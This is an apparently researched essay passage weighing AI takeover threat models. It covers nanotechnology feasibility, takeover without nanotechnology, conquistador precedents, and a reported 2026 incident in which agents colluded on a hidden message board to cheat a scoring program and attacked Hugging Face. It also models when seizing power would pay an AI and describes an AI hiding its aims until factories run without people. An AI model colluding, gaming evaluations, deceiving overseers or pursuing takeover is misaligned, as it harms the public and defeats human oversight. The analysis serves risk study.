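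Physicists instead mostly use density functional theory, an approximation that follows the overall density of the electrons rather than every electron's relation to every other. The computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so ten times as much computing handles a system only about 2.2 times as large. The approximation's errors can also be larger than the small energy differences that determine the outcome of a reaction, as with the two competing bonds in CBN's first tool.

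#### The pace of the laboratory

Titotal bases most of the estimate on practical work. People have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and find out why the last experiment failed. For an AI to use robots for this, somebody would first have to build the laboratory without nanotechnology. Moriarty also thought that people were "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario.

Sixty years is a guess, as titotal says, and it assumed the 2023 pace of research. CBN's results came sooner than the word "dead" would suggest. But enthusiasts have a worse record of prediction. According to titotal, Drexler suggested in 1995 that nanotechnology would arrive around 2015, and Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that it would arrive by 2010.

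Another critic of the scenario argues that no design of this kind would work the first time. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time because the chips on it are well understood. There is no catalog of well-understood parts for molecular machines. To make one, somebody has to build the parts and measure how they behave, and experiments on other things would provide little of the information.

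Yudkowsky similarly writes that people can solve very hard problems if they get many tries, but he doesn't expect them to make a powerful AI safe on the first one. Why, then, would an AI find a nanofactory easier? He would presumably answer that a superintelligence is much better than we are at getting things right, but that answer is weaker for an AI ten times as capable as a person. The AI's position is easier in one way, though, because if its first batch of proteins doesn't work, it has lost a little money and can order another, provided nobody has become suspicious.

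### Stronger than biology

In a reply to titotal, Yudkowsky said he had mostly stopped using the word "diamondoid" because it made people worry that nobody knows how to build diamond in this way. He now preferred to talk about "covalently bonded" bacteria. titotal objected that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, the strong bonds in which atoms share electrons. These bonds hold every protein chain together, though much weaker forces give most folded chains their shape.

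Yudkowsky answered that this was what he had meant. A structure breaks at its weakest point, so steel beams joined with tape are only as strong as the tape. He thinks evolution missed stronger designs because it can only reach designs through small changes that are each useful on their own. As evidence, he said that freely rotating wheels have evolved in only three known cases, although they are very useful.

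The blogger bhauth, in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* (2023), gives a chemical explanation instead. Adding carbon to diamond requires highly reactive molecules, and making those requires extreme conditions inside a container far larger than a cell. The minerals in bone dissolve in water, and proteins can carry them where the body needs them. Enzymes routinely join carbon atoms, but they rely on nearby groups of atoms to steady the half-made bond. Diamond requires attaching a fourth carbon to an atom that already has three, which is especially hard. A reader who had suggested that enzymes might manage it came to agree that it would be very hard.

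bhauth also disputes the example of the wheel. Several kinds of protein rotate, and cells use few of them because parts that move back and forth are usually smaller and do the job. Where strength mattered, evolution often found it. Spider silk can be stronger than steel of the same volume.

bhauth's account seems the better explanation of why we don't have diamond bones. It also bears directly on the scenario, because the protein machine in the beaker would be working in water, and the reactive molecules that build diamond would react with the water first. CBN avoids this problem with a vacuum chamber and a powerful refrigerator, the kind of large equipment that bhauth says such chemistry needs. The scenario needs a way to go from wet, soft machines to dry, hard ones, and nobody has described one in enough detail to check.

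That is a strong objection to diamond but not to every material harder than protein. Some algae use proteins to help build glass shells in seawater. An AI could look for a material that is easier to make than diamond and still stiff enough. Stiffness also has disadvantages, because enzymes work partly by bending around a molecule and then letting it go.

### The replies

Cells are the best evidence that self-copying molecular machines are possible, a point Soares made about ribosomes. Under good conditions, some bacteria copy themselves in about 20 minutes. titotal accepts this and is over 95 percent confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria could exist, but puts the chance for a diamond version at no more than 10 percent.

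A commenter on titotal's essay who expected a million superintelligences by 2030 put the chance of some sort of extremely powerful nanofactory at about 50 percent, and the chance that it would be made of diamond-like material at about 5 percent. titotal roughly agreed about diamond, but disagreed about how much a million superintelligences could do in a few years and whether there would be a million of them. The commenter thought experiments or computing, rather than ideas, would limit progress. titotal expected experiments to be the limit, and doubted that anyone could set up enough of them within a year.

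Yudkowsky's favorite reply is that people have been wrong about this before. Critics used to ask him how even a superintelligence could predict the way proteins fold, and in *AGI Ruin* he remarks that "one hears less of this after the advent of AlphaFold 2", which largely solved the problem in 2020. He told another critic that the same style of argument, made in 2008, would have ruled out AlphaFold. His own argument required only that a superintelligence could choose special proteins that fold in predictable ways, not that it could predict how any protein folds.

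That last point is the most useful part of the reply. A biologist has to explain whatever proteins nature has made, but an inventor can ignore every design whose behavior is hard to calculate. CBN's second tool supports his point. The calculated margin for the first tool was too small to predict the result, so the researchers chose a second design with a larger margin, and it worked as they hoped.

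AlphaFold itself is weaker support, because it learned from past experiments and there is no comparable collection of results for molecular machines. An AI would have to create one or manage without it.

Simulation may also get much better. In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, which contains more than 100 million density functional calculations on molecules of up to 350 atoms. AI models trained on such data can give similar answers about 10,000 times faster. But they also reproduce the errors in those calculations, so they help an inventor search more designs without making each prediction more reliable.

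Chip designers study a single transistor in detail, then treat it as a simple component when they design a circuit with millions of them. An AI could do the same with molecular parts. It would need demanding calculations only for the parts, and would not have to simulate the whole machine atom by atom. It would still have to know that the parts behave as calculated, and the catalog of parts is still missing.

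### What AI protein design can do

The first stage of Yudkowsky's scenario has partly happened. Researchers now use AI to design proteins that should fold into a shape they choose. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins, and the other half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold.

The easiest job for a designed protein is to stick to a chosen target. Martin Pacesa and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, found that on average about 46 percent of the designs they tested did so. Researchers used to screen thousands of candidates to find a few that worked. Making proteins that carry out reactions is harder. Anna Lauko, Samuel Pellock and colleagues (2025), in *Computational design of serine hydrolases*, designed enzymes that completed all the steps of a reaction that natural enzymes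 perform, though much less efficiently than the best natural ones.

Machines with moving parts are even harder to design. In 2022 Baker's group designed proteins that assembled into an axle inside a ring. The parts could sit in different positions relative to each other, but they had no motor to drive them.

Nothing in this work comes close to the machine that Yudkowsky's fourth stage needs. The nearest natural equivalent is the ribosome, which makes only proteins and, in bacteria, is built from more than 50 proteins and several strands of RNA. Even the easiest part of the job looks difficult at today's success rates. If a machine needs 20 different proteins, each design works 46 percent of the time, and the AI orders one design for each protein, the chance that all of them work is about one in five million.

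The AI could order ten designs for each part, which would raise the chance of having at least one good version of everything to about 96 percent. But somebody would have to test 200 proteins to find the good ones, because mixing them all together would fill the beaker with parts that don't fit. Ordering more designs at once could greatly reduce the number of experimental rounds, but not to zero. The calculation is also optimistic, since it treats every part as if it only had to stick to something.

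Better models will raise the 46 percent. But for a machine with 20 parts, each design would have to work about 97 percent of the time to give an even chance that every part in a single order works, and the parts would still have to work together.

### What a mind ten times as capable could change

In the week Yudkowsky allows, his AI has over 19,000 years to think. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person has the equivalent of most of one person's working year in the same week. His estimate is therefore irrelevant to a moderately superhuman AI unless one person could design the machine in under a year. If so, somebody would probably have come much closer by now, even in a field this small.

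An AI that does the work of ten people would make more difference here than in a large field, but not a dramatic one. It would add about a sixth to a group the size of CBN's. If an owner ran 12,000 copies, the group would have far more thinking than it could use and would run short of microscopes. AI could also help run the microscopes. Moriarty has suggested using it to interpret images, restore damaged needles and position atoms, and it could do this through the night. But samples and instruments would still take time to make.

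Better ideas would matter most. Changing one atom in the core of a tool helped turn an unreliable process into one that worked every time, and a mind that understood chemistry, physics and protein design equally well might find many such changes. It might also see that everyone has been working on the wrong material, whereas someone with ordinary abilities could spend years following a poor route.

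Suppose that getting from CBN's current position to a self-copying machine takes 200 week-long experiments, each depending on the one before. The figure of 200 is invented, and probably optimistic. The work would take almost four years even if the thinking took no time. A better mind that needed only a quarter as many experiments would take about a year. To finish in a month, it would have to succeed in four experiments.

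An AI ten times as capable as a person could plausibly shorten decades of work on nanotechnology to many years, and a great many copies might shorten it further. To design and build nanotechnology within weeks, it would have to be right almost every time about things nobody has measured. A vastly superior mind might manage that. No known law of physics forbids it, and critics who rely on the limits of today's simulations can't rule out better methods. But the arguments for it concern what such a mind could do in principle, and they give no reason to think that ten times human capability is enough.

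Epoch AI complains that almost nobody tries to estimate how long a given AI would need to develop a particular technology. For nanotechnology, CBN's researchers could help with such an estimate by reporting how many rounds of experiment they needed to get from their first attempt at moving carbon to a method that works 93 percent of the time.

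## Would a takeover need nanotechnology?

In Yudkowsky's scenario, molecular nanotechnology lets the AI overpower everyone and then frees it from human industry. If an AI needed years to develop nanotechnology, it might still overpower people by other means, so the delay alone wouldn't prove that it had to work with them as one more participant in the economy. Replacing human industry would be harder, because making AI chips takes a supply chain that crosses much of the world, and running them takes electricity from grids that people maintain. Anyone who expects a takeover without nanotechnology has to explain both how the AI would gain control and how its computers would keep running.

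### Money, people and machines

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI that learns more like the human brain does, not from language models. He thinks a small group could take this AI from seeming irrelevant to strongly superhuman within two years, using little computing power. He compares the result to a million fast, telepathic copies of von Neumann.

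Byrnes uses the term "free energy" for opportunities that nobody has taken yet, such as businesses nobody has started, chips nobody has hacked, secured or bid for, and people nobody has protected from manipulation. A situation that offers a person no free energy might offer a superintelligence a great deal.

Byrnes doubts that well-behaved AIs will use up these opportunities before a hostile one arrives, as some people hope. Even if mediocre AIs had spread around the world for five years, he argues, a far stronger kind could outbid or crush them because it would find opportunities they had missed. He thinks that adding more stages between today's AI and superintelligence wouldn't help, because the AI at one stage or more would still be strong enough to overwhelm everything before it. He concludes that some AI will almost unavoidably get a decisive strategic advantage.

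A commenter replied that people would build weaker versions of the new AI first, probably combining them with language models. The commenter estimated that an AI would need 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from a skilled human's level at the board game Go to far beyond the best human. If that is typical, other people and AIs would have some time to copy each advance and defend against it.

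The argument also implies much smaller gains for an AI that is worth ten people. Its free energy is limited to opportunities that ten capable people could find, and many such groups are already looking for them.

In the discussion of his post, Byrnes sketched how a superintelligence could take over without nanotechnology. Within days or weeks, it might earn or steal a great deal of money and break into nearly every computer in the world. Its copies could then get people to stop rival AIs and spread new diseases by hiring, bribing, persuading, threatening or tricking them. He said that he hadn't thought very hard about it and that better strategies might exist.

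His evidence about computers is that even the most capable hacking groups can't keep each other out. This suggests that almost nothing is secure, but also that a group with far more than ten skilled members can break into most things and still not control the world, partly because its rivals can do the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a slower version on the If Anyone Builds It website. They expect an AI to use our computers, industrial machines and laboratories until it has something better. For example, existing robots could build more efficient robot factories until the AI no longer needed people. They point out that humans started out naked on the savannah and still built a technological civilization, whereas an AI would start with our factories. But our ancestors took tens of thousands of years or more, so the comparison is better evidence that an AI could do this than that it could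 do it quickly.

Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells a story like this. An AI called Sable, owned by the fictional company Galvanic, copies itself onto outside computers. It steals cryptocurrency, recruits people, and sets up factories and laboratories. Then it releases an engineered disease, and people give it more and more computing power, hoping it will find a cure.

For most of the plot of Yudkowsky's book, exotic nanotechnology is no longer the main threat, a change one reader welcomed. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also describes a scenario in which disease kills people. But according to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Sable finally becomes independent of people through either robot factories or nanotechnology, "whichever happens faster".

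Sable is much more than ten times as capable as a person. In its first run, as quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one mind thinks across 200,000 chips for sixteen hours. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that a person thinking sixteen hours a day would need 14,000 years to have as many thoughts, if each thought was worth one English word. That makes Sable equivalent to about five million people thinking for those sixteen hours, or half a million AIs that are each ten times as capable as a person. AI in Context retold the story in a video with many separate copies in place of one mind, to show that the danger doesn't depend on a new kind of AI, but the plot still requires an enormous number of copies.

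Alexander thinks the single giant mind is an extra assumption that needed defending. He also thinks an AI could take over without hacking, secrecy or seizing factories, because he expects investors to compete to build automated factories and expects companies to give AIs control of the economy for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Who would keep the power on

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Sable needs people for a while. It doesn't release a disease that kills everyone at once, because it couldn't survive without people to maintain the data centers.

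A reader of Byrnes's post thinks that takeover stories usually underrate this problem. Robots, chips and power plants depend on a constant supply of parts and repairs, and the reader expects that power grids would collapse within days of a general breakdown. The reader therefore thinks that killing people is easier than automating enough of the economy to do without them. Some future technology might remove the need for supply chains, but the reader expects it to take at least a year of real-world experiments, and thinks an AI that escaped from its company before then could do little.

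Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth drops dead, leaving one AI as capable as von Neumann, running on a chip connected to a solar panel, and two robots it could control. He doesn't see what would stop it. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips reportedly last for decades. The robots could collect more of both from houses and data centers and build more robots out of scrap. Making new chips would take a long time, but the AI could use slow, simple machines that no company would find profitable today.

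Whether a takeover would need nanotechnology depends mostly on how much computing the AI needs. A data-center chip that draws 700 watts around the clock would need batteries and about ten 400-watt rooftop panels, which average perhaps 70 watts each over day and night. Two robots could set that up. An AI that needed a hundred chips would need about a thousand panels, and the robots would have to find and connect them before the grid failed. Byrnes expects future AI to need very little computing, while the reader expects the first dangerous AIs to need a lot.

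The thought experiment also shows how much more slowly an AI's robots would multiply without nanotechnology. If the robots could double their number every six months, two would become a million in nine and a half years. At the doubling time Drexler estimated for molecular machines, the same growth would take just over two days. The delay wouldn't matter if nobody were left alive, but a disease that killed nine people in ten would leave about 800 million, who could easily smash a few robots.

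So an AI without nanotechnology would have good reason not to kill the people who keep its computers running. It might still try to rule them, since every human ruler has depended on other people's work. Byrnes asked why an AI couldn't do what Joseph Stalin did, since Stalin became a dictator without superhuman intelligence. The reader replied that Stalin already held a powerful office and spent years making and breaking alliances. Needing to do the same would slow a takeover but not make it impossible, and the reader agreed that AIs might take over in the long run.

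### Whether the cleverer side wins

An AI that wanted to rule people would need its intelligence to make up for starting without money, office or legal rights. Grace finds little evidence that intelligence does this. Besides noting that elephants don't rule gnats, she points to differences among people. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are slightly more intelligent than average. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, doesn't have much influence in the world. She adds that many people who become rich or famous through their abilities are writers, actors or comedians, who display their intelligence more than they use it to make decisions. Scientists and engineers, who do use it to make decisions, become rich and famous less often.

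One reply is that people are all about equally clever, so differences among them can't show what a much better mind would do. Grace responds that in chess, the best players are rated about 2,000 points above the worst. Amateurs are perhaps 400 to 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random, so the human range is not obviously narrow.

The evidence about people is still weaker than it looks. Someone with an IQ of 130 is in about the top 2% of the population but is far from being worth ten capable people. As a commenter under Grace's essay points out, studies seldom measure IQs above 130, and the wealthiest people may be above that. Clever people also have different aims, and most of them aren't trying to rule anyone. Mensa might be a major force if all its members wanted the same thing and trusted each other completely, and copies of one AI could come much closer to that. So Grace's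 examples are strong evidence against a takeover by one somewhat cleverer AI, but only weak evidence against a takeover by many cooperating copies.

An AI would also have disadvantages that clever people don't. Grace calls AIs "intrinsically untrustworthy" employees, because nobody understands them well enough to know how they will behave. People may prefer to give important jobs to someone else, even if they lose something by doing so.

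People would have AI as well. Grace observes that an AI that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator. If people have tools as good as the AI trying to outwit them, its lead might be small. She concedes that an AI acting for itself would keep an advantage in situations that change quickly, as struggles for power often do. Another commenter argues that two AIs would beat a person working with an AI, because the person would slow the AI down.

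A bigger worry is that the AI trying to take over may be a copy of the model that the police, banks and army use to detect attacks, so they would be relying on their opponent for defense. Using tools from a different developer would reduce the danger, although models trained in similar ways may share the same faults.

A slow attack would also give defenders time to learn. In one future Grace imagines, advertisements become much better but people soon learn to resist them, and brilliant AI prosecutors face equally brilliant AI defense lawyers. Nobody knows whether defenders would keep up in a contest with higher stakes.

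An AI that needed people to act for it would also have to persuade them, and it could hold far more conversations than any human campaigner. If 200,000 instances each held ten-minute conversations back to back, they would have 28.8 million a day, enough to reach every adult in the United States in about nine days if everyone answered.

But reaching people is much easier than getting a general to disobey orders or an engineer to sabotage a power station, and in politics other AIs would be working for the opposing side. Grace imagines AIs that are very persuasive but gain little power, because everyone understands what they want. That protection depends on people knowing that they are talking to an AI and what it wants, and an AI seeking power would try to hide both.

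### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Some people think minorities with a slight advantage have taken over before. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo 2020) describes three European conquests of the early sixteenth century.

| Conquest | Europeans involved | Local help | Disorder at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés in the Aztec empire, 1519–1521 | About 500 at first, 1,000 in the final assault | 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors | Smallpox |
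| Francisco Pizarro in the Inca empire, from 1532 | 168 at first | Inca generals and a puppet ruler | Civil war and a plague |
| Afonso de Albuquerque in Indian Ocean ports, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Allies from local conflicts | No plague or civil war |

The invaders had better weapons, but Kokotajlo doesn't think weapons fully explain the result. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo suggests that the difference was cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which the conquerors had learned from earlier conquests. They judged well whom to befriend and when they could get away with breaking a promise, while their opponents often misjudged them. The conquerors managed this even while fighting among themselves, as when Cortés had to defeat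 a Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small AI with only a modest advantage could sometimes take over, perhaps without inventing any new physical technology. He imagines a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. The group with AI advisers wins, and by then the advisers have become its real rulers.

Historians usually stress the role of local allies first when explaining these conquests. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, the Spaniards made up about 1 percent of their own side. Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés* also mentions that Cortés retook the city with Indian allies after a three-month siege. Many of these allies wanted to end Aztec rule, so the war was partly a rebellion that the Spaniards joined, organized and later betrayed. The precedent is still worrying, because a small party can win by taking sides in other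 people's conflicts, and an AI would find many of them.

Disease is the other qualification. Smallpox killed many people on both sides in Mexico and caused chaos, and a plague had already reached the Incas. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo added that such takeovers might happen only in times of disruption, but he withdrew the addition after reading three long history books. Afonso's campaign supports the withdrawal, since it succeeded without an epidemic. But Afonso wanted only a few strategic ports, which is much less than ruling the empires behind them.

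Kokotajlo says that he isn't a historian and hasn't studied the cases in detail. He argues that the three successes aren't cherry-picked, because the conquerors came from one small region within a few decades, but they are still a poor guide to how often such attempts work. The cases do show that conquest is possible with very few people and no secure supplies. They also show that conquerors can rule people whose labor they need. Pizarro gave orders through a captive emperor, and the Spaniards later used puppet rulers.

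The conquerors had some advantages that a 10x AI would lack. They could eat local food and drink local water, and nobody at home could switch them off. Their opponents knew almost nothing about them, whereas people have been writing about hostile AIs for decades. The conquerors may have been cunning, but none of them succeeded alone, and a thousand soldiers are more like a hundred 10x AIs than one.

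### What AI systems did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a very hard hacking test that each was meant to take alone. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found each other on a secret message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and formed a hierarchy in which a leading agent assigned jobs to others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

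The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why.

The agents don't seem to have wanted power. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that much of their discussion was about how to pass impossible parts of the test by tricking the scoring program. The investigators thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

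This is the best evidence so far that many copies can act together against people outside their company without anyone telling them to. The agents cooperated within days, though Karnofsky's readers had doubted that AIs would. They also had something like a small organization's memory, since the agent that created the board passed its work on to a successor with more computing budget when its own was running out. But only a few percent of the agents taking the test were on the board.

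The attack is much weaker evidence about power over a society, because breaking into one company doesn't give an attacker control of factories, police or voters. The handover between leaders also shows that the agents could work only as long as somebody else's computing budget lasted.

Nearly all the investigation's data came from July 7 to 13, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation*. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May and that the breach of its own systems continued after July 13, but the investigators didn't study either. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra gives her personal view that the incident was a major warning and might be the last one we get. The incident alone doesn't establish that, but it is reasonable to worry that agents with a more ambitious aim would be more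 careful to avoid being noticed.

### When trade stops paying

Even an AI that could seize power might do better by trading. Hall argued that an AI gains more by specializing and buying whatever else it needs than by working alone. Like any argument for trade, this holds only while its trading partners have something worth buying.

Suppose the whole economy is worth 100 units to an AI, and it gets 10 by trading. If it seized control and people stopped cooperating, it would keep only the part of the economy that its own machines could run. If it tried and failed, it would get nothing. It gains from trying when

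*p* × 100 × *f* > 10,

where *p* is its chance of success and *f* is the share of the economy that its machines could run.

| Share its machines could run | Value of winning | Chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | None |
| 20% | 20 | Over 50% |
| 50% | 50 | Over 20% |
| 100% | 100 | Over 10% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how an AI with unchanged goals could be a reliable trading partner at first and dangerous later. Nanotechnology matters so much in the original scenario because it would move the AI from the top row to the bottom row within days, whereas robot factories would take years.

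The AI's earnings from trade also affect whether a takeover attempt is worthwhile. If it earns 40 units, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is over 40 percent, even if it is fully independent. But Grace expects owners to collect the proceeds. An AI that got only 1 unit would gain from an attempt with a 5 percent chance of success as soon as its machines could run a fifth of the economy. Owners could therefore make conflict less attractive by giving AIs a substantial share of the proceeds, though this would also give the AIs money and influence.

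Grace raises a more basic objection, that most goals don't require taking over anything. Ruling the universe might help her find good romance, for example, but it would take an absurd amount of effort. Taking over might be easier for an AI than for her, but she doubts it would be so much easier that it became the best way to pursue most goals. An AI that wants a bigger market share for its owner may do best by selling things. Her objection is strong while a takeover is difficult and risky, but weakens as the required chance in the last column falls.

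The table also assumes that seizing power means losing people's work. A ruler who keeps people working loses much less, so an AI in the top row might still want to rule.

The peaceful sequence that Hall described doesn't require AIs to decide to attack. At first AIs sell their thinking and buy everything physical from people. Then companies build automated factories because automation is cheaper, and AIs start buying parts, repairs and electricity from other AIs. More and more of the economy would consist of AIs trading with each other. People would still have a comparative advantage in something, but that guarantees them a living only if their work is worth more than the food, land and energy they use, plus the trouble of dealing with them. Horses could still do useful work after the tractor arrived, but for most of them the work wasn't worth the cost of their feed.

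People might do well anyway if they still owned the machines and the law still protected their property. Grace's assumption that humans own the AIs matters more at the end of this process than at the beginning, because by then ownership would be most of what people had left to bargain with. Whether AIs would keep respecting that ownership depends on their goals.

One reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that an AI that had to rely on robot factories would seem friendly for as long as it needed people to help build them. It would tell investors and governments how much they stood to gain, and people would learn whether they could trust it only when the factories could run without human help. The reader thinks this slow route might give people two or three chances to correct a mistake, because everyone can see a factory, but they would have to use those chances while the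 AI still needed them.
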